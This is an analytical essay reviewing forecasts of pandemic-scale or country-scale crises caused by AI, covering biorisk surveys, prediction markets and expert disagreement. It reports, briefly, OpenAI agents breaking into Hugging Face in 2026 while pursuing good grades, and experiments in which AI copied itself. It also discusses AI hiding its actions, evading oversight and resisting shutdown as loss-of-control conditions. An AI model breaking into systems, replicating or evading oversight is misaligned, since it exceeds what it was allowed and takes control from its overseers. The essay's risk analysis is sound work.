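In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Over three years, that would raise the risk from 0.9% to 4.4%. The experts thought that safeguards on AI models, combined with mandatory screening of orders for genetic material, would remove most of the increase.

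A second survey shows how much a result like the 2025 trial would matter. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict that trial. Their median guess was that 27% of the AI group would finish, against an actual 5%. Virologists were the furthest off, with a median of 40%. After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median risk for 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. (This survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage.)

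Parry and colleagues also asked what the forecasters would think if a later trial found that AI helped much more:

| Novices with AI who finish the core tasks | Median forecast of the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

The forecasts rise much more slowly than the success rates. They fit a simple rule quite well, in which the risk starts at 0.2% and rises by 0.02 percentage points for each percentage point of success. By that rule, two-thirds of the risk at the lowest success rate is unrelated to AI helping beginners. It presumably comes from accidents, which the survey counts as human-caused, and from people who already have the skills.

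GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the danger from a lone attacker. In its scenario, AI enables another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a fairly complex pathogen and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. This implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 ÷ 0.0085).

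That is a disaster, but only a seventh of the 10 million deaths that would make a crisis pandemic-scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold of 100,000 deaths is a hundredth of that 10 million. The chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 must therefore be lower than any of these percentages, perhaps much lower. Containment accounts for much of the difference, because health services can stop an outbreak even when an attacker has succeeded at everything else.

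### A person's crime or the agents'?

If a person sets out to cause an epidemic and agents help, the person is responsible and the agents are a tool. But the agents could be a cause in the strong sense if the person would have failed without them. Taken at face value, the experts' figures, which rise from 0.3% to 1.5%, imply that AI would account for four out of five such epidemics.

Some of that AI wouldn't count as agents. In the trial, people asked for advice and did all the work themselves, which requires only a chatbot. An agent that planned the work, placed the orders and ran the equipment would contribute much more to the result, but there is far less evidence about what such an agent could achieve.

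It seems much less plausible that agents would start a pandemic on their own in the next few years. They would need a reason to cause one, and OpenAI's agents in July 2026 were only trying to get good grades. They would also have to get people or machines to do laboratory work and release a pathogen without anyone stopping them. Axios's sequence starts with a human attacker, and even in the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, the pandemic comes from terrorists or careless research.

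Careless research is the most credible way agents could help cause a pandemic that no human intended. Scientists already use AI to plan risky experiments, and pathogens can escape from laboratories by accident. If agents let laboratories run twice as many of these experiments and the accident rate per experiment stayed the same, accidents would double.

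## What forecasters and experts say about the odds

Nobody has published a good forecast of a pandemic-scale or country-scale crisis caused by AI agents in the next few years. The published odds are for disasters that are much smaller, much larger or much further in the future. Most also count harm from any kind of AI, not just agents.

### The nearest published figures

The closest match in size is the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), a survey of 111 American national security professionals. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) recruited them through professional networks and warn that people who already see AI as an important issue may be overrepresented.

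The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts about AI, which had 339 experts in November 2025 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), also from the institute, gives the experts' median answers from May and June 2026, along with those of the public and of superforecasters, who have an outstanding record in past forecasting contests. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk three times, showing them each other's answers between rounds (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

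Two websites collect forecasts from volunteers. On Metaculus people submit probabilities, and on Manifold they bet, mostly with play money. By January 2025, 136 people had answered Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, with a median of 80%. Ten months later only five more people had answered and the median hadn't changed, so the figure doesn't reflect anything that happened in 2026. Two Metaculus users, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), asked in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* whether people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for such a disaster before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and it didn't happen.

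The table also includes Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*.

| Source, date and number of people | Event | Deadline | Chance | Compared with the pandemic-scale thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Security and Technology, April–July 2026, 111 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people | 2050 | 40% of respondents said 5% or more | The same number of deaths |
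| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026, expert panel | An AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | End of 2050 | 62% | A 200,000th of the deaths, or 0.8% of the cost |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026, expert panel | AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if it is rapid | 80 times the deaths |
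| Saeri and colleagues, September–November 2025, part of a panel of 272 | AI weapons or cyberattacks kill over 1 million people, cost over $100 billion or do comparable harm to society | September 2030 | 21% | A tenth of the deaths, or 0.8% of the cost |
| Metaculus, November 2025, 141 | An AI malfunction causes 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage | Before 2032 | 80% | A 100,000th of the deaths, or 0.008% of the cost |
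| Metaculus, November 2025, 41 | An AI malfunction causes 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage | Before 2032 | 40% | A 10,000th of the deaths, or 1.7% of the cost |
| Manifold, July 2025, 70 | An AI incident causes 100 deaths or $1 billion of losses | End of 2030 | 71% | A 100,000th of the deaths, or 0.008% of the cost |

The high percentages are all for events much smaller than a pandemic-scale crisis. The CrowdStrike crash cost the largest US companies about five times the $1 billion in the Metaculus question.

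### Limits on a forecast nobody made

The Forecasting Research Institute's two questions put rough limits on the chance of a pandemic-scale AI crisis. The chance is no higher than that of AI causing more than 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, since a pandemic-scale crisis would easily exceed that threshold. It is at least as high as the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity, which would be about 36 times as deadly as COVID-19.

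The experts gave a 25% chance that the smaller event, if it happens at all, happens by 2031. That implies:

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16%

To be consistent, they should therefore put the chance of a pandemic-scale AI crisis by about 2031 between 0.08% and 16%, or between 1% and 16% if AI progresses rapidly. These ranges are approximate because they come from multiplying the medians of two separate questions. Superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70% chance by 2050, which raises the upper limit to about 18%. The public gave the smaller event a 35% chance.

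The odds of a pandemic-scale or country-scale crisis are probably well below the upper limit, since far more accidents kill 50 people than kill millions. The forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Fewer expected it to come from deliberate use of AI as a weapon, which includes the engineered pandemics that could kill millions.

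The upper limit is less reliable for a crisis in one small country. In Jamaica the threshold is about $1.1 billion, and a long failure of the payment system might kill fewer than 50 people. For the United States, the panel's forecasts of cybercrime are more useful. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. If AI progresses rapidly, the experts' median forecast for 2031 is $70 billion, with a 25% chance of at least $93 billion. Even $93 billion is only about 6% of the American threshold of $1.5 trillion, although reports to the FBI leave out most of the output a country would lose in a long blackout.

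### From 2050 to the next three years

The Institute for Security and Technology used the right number of deaths but a distant deadline. If the danger is the same every year, a chance *P* over *n* years converts to a yearly chance like this:

yearly chance = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

For a respondent who gave exactly 5% by 2050, 24 years away:

- **One year:** 1 − 0.95^(1/24) ≈ 0.21%
- **Three years:** 1 − 0.95^(3/24) ≈ 0.64%

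On this assumption, the median respondent's three-year figure would be below 0.64%, because fewer than half of the respondents gave 5% or more. But the danger probably varies from year to year. The median respondent expected AI to match people in general ability around 2032, and may expect most of the risk after that. Someone who agrees with Amodei that the danger begins in 2027 would put more of the risk in the next few years.

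Manifold's traders gave a separate figure for each year, which makes it possible to work out the chance of a first $1 billion incident in any year, given none before:

- **2026:** 22%
- **2027:** 17%
- **2028:** 15%
- **2029:** 4%
- **2030:** 36%

There is no obvious reason why 2029 should be so much safer than 2030. The differences are mostly noise from a small market, so no single figure on it is strong evidence.

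### What AI executives expect

The most alarming short-term prediction does not include a probability. Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, published by Axios on 9 October, that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately planning for the political backlash after an AI disaster. They anticipate a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi that they expect a major event within 6 to 12 months of the report, between April and October 2027.

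Except for the largest catastrophes, nothing in the table is as close to a country-scale crisis as the event these executives describe. But as a forecast, this is very loose, because Curi doesn't report how many insiders said it, how confident they were, or how long the services would be down. A bank outage of a few hours might count as a major event, but it would have to last about a week to be a country-scale crisis. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's scenarios "are not treated as inevitable", and Anthropic declined to comment.

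The insiders know what unreleased models can do, which gives them an advantage over outside forecasters. But their estimate is not independent of Amodei's, since he had publicly given the same 6–12 months a month earlier. The companies also hope to influence the laws that politicians would pass after a disaster, so they have a reason to discuss one beforehand.

### Loss of control

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control of AI. Axios adds that AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

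The Safety Report came out in February, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In that attack, the agents showed more progress in getting into real systems than in hiding or resisting shutdown. Even if the report's conclusion still holds, it offers little reassurance about a crisis in one country, which could happen without humanity as a whole losing control.

The security professionals were more worried about the future. A third of them expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it.

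Two Manifold markets cover much smaller events. In one of them, *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, 26 traders in May 2026 gave a 25% chance that such an incident would do over $100 million of damage during 2026. The July attack did far less damage than that.

In April 2025, 18 traders on Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* gave an 82% chance that an AI will copy itself onto at least 50 devices before 2030. Under the rules, which come from a Metaculus question, the copying must continue without human control, at least one copy must make further copies, and at least ten of the devices must have a different owner from the rest. The replication experiments of 2026 wouldn't count because they involved too few machines, all of them in tests. Spreading to 50 laptops could count even if the AI did no damage, so someone could accept the 82% estimate and still consider a national crisis very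 unlikely.

### Why 20% and 0.12% stayed apart

Some of these disagreements persist after long discussion. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to debate for eight weeks in the spring of 2023 whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction, or a collapse lasting a million years to under a million people or under $1 trillion of yearly output.

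The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Nor did they disagree about whether powerful AI would arrive by 2100, which both groups thought about 90% likely. They still disagreed about:

- how soon AI would far exceed people at everything that matters
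- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing every human would remain difficult even for advanced AI
- how well society would respond

The two groups reached these estimates from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group reasoned that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. Their estimates were much closer for a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group.

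For a pandemic-scale crisis, society's response matters far more than whether AI could kill everyone.

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions whose answers would bring the groups' views closer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The 2026 experiments showed AI copying itself under easy conditions, so they answer the question at most partly.

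### How wording moves the numbers

The same two groups also estimated the chance that over 60% of humanity would die within five years. The median was 32% in the worried group and 1% among the sceptics, which was eight times the sceptics' figure for an existential catastrophe. Both events would be far worse than COVID-19, but the sceptics' answer changed much more between the two questions than it did over eight weeks of argument.

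Whether a question counts financial damage as well as deaths can matter just as much. In early 2025, Manifold's traders gave a 32% chance that AI would cause a million deaths or $100 billion of damage before 2030. A year later, eight traders on Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* gave a 3% chance of a million deaths by 2030. The second question has no threshold for financial damage and excludes harm that people direct, so a $100 billion cyberattack by criminals using AI could satisfy the first question but not the second. The forecasts also came from different people at different times, which may explain some of the gap.

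Metaculus' malfunction question likewise excludes disasters that people ordered or caused through negligence, so most attacks that criminals and governments might carry out with agents wouldn't count.

Saeri and colleagues include harms that nobody can measure in deaths or dollars. The severity scale from MIT FutureTech puts a "total surveillance state" in the same class as a million deaths, and the experts had to classify each harm by its most severe part. The researchers raised the lower limit for financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.

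Even careful researchers can misreport a forecast. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a case in which the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted what share of its members would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The institute first reported this share as the probability of rapid progress, which is a different quantity, and later corrected the text.

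Estimates also depend on who is asked. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, but a minority who gave very high figures raised the mean to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of around 50% to nearly the same question among the audience of a Harvard event about the danger.

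Individual guesses vary even more. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns after warning* (2026) reports that another Anthropic employee put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has put the danger at 10–20%, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

### Why the middle is empty

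Forecasters can check a question about $1 billion of damage against past accidents and cyberattacks. For a crisis that kills ten million people, they have very few disasters on the scale of COVID-19 to learn from, and AI caused none of them. Such a crisis probably also attracts less research than extinction, which has no precedent but is studied because the stakes are so high.

Such a question would also be hard to settle. The deaths and economic losses might not be clear for years, and somebody would then have to decide whether AI agents caused the crisis or only contributed to it. Forecasters who expect a long argument over the answer have little reason to spend time on the question.

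A question about one country would be easier to write. For example, forecasters could estimate the probability that, before 2030, a cyberattack will leave at least a quarter of some country's people without electricity, hospital care or payment systems for a week, with official investigators finding that AI agents carried out most of the attack. Comparing those estimates with forecasts that drop the condition about agents would show how much of the risk forecasters attribute to AI.
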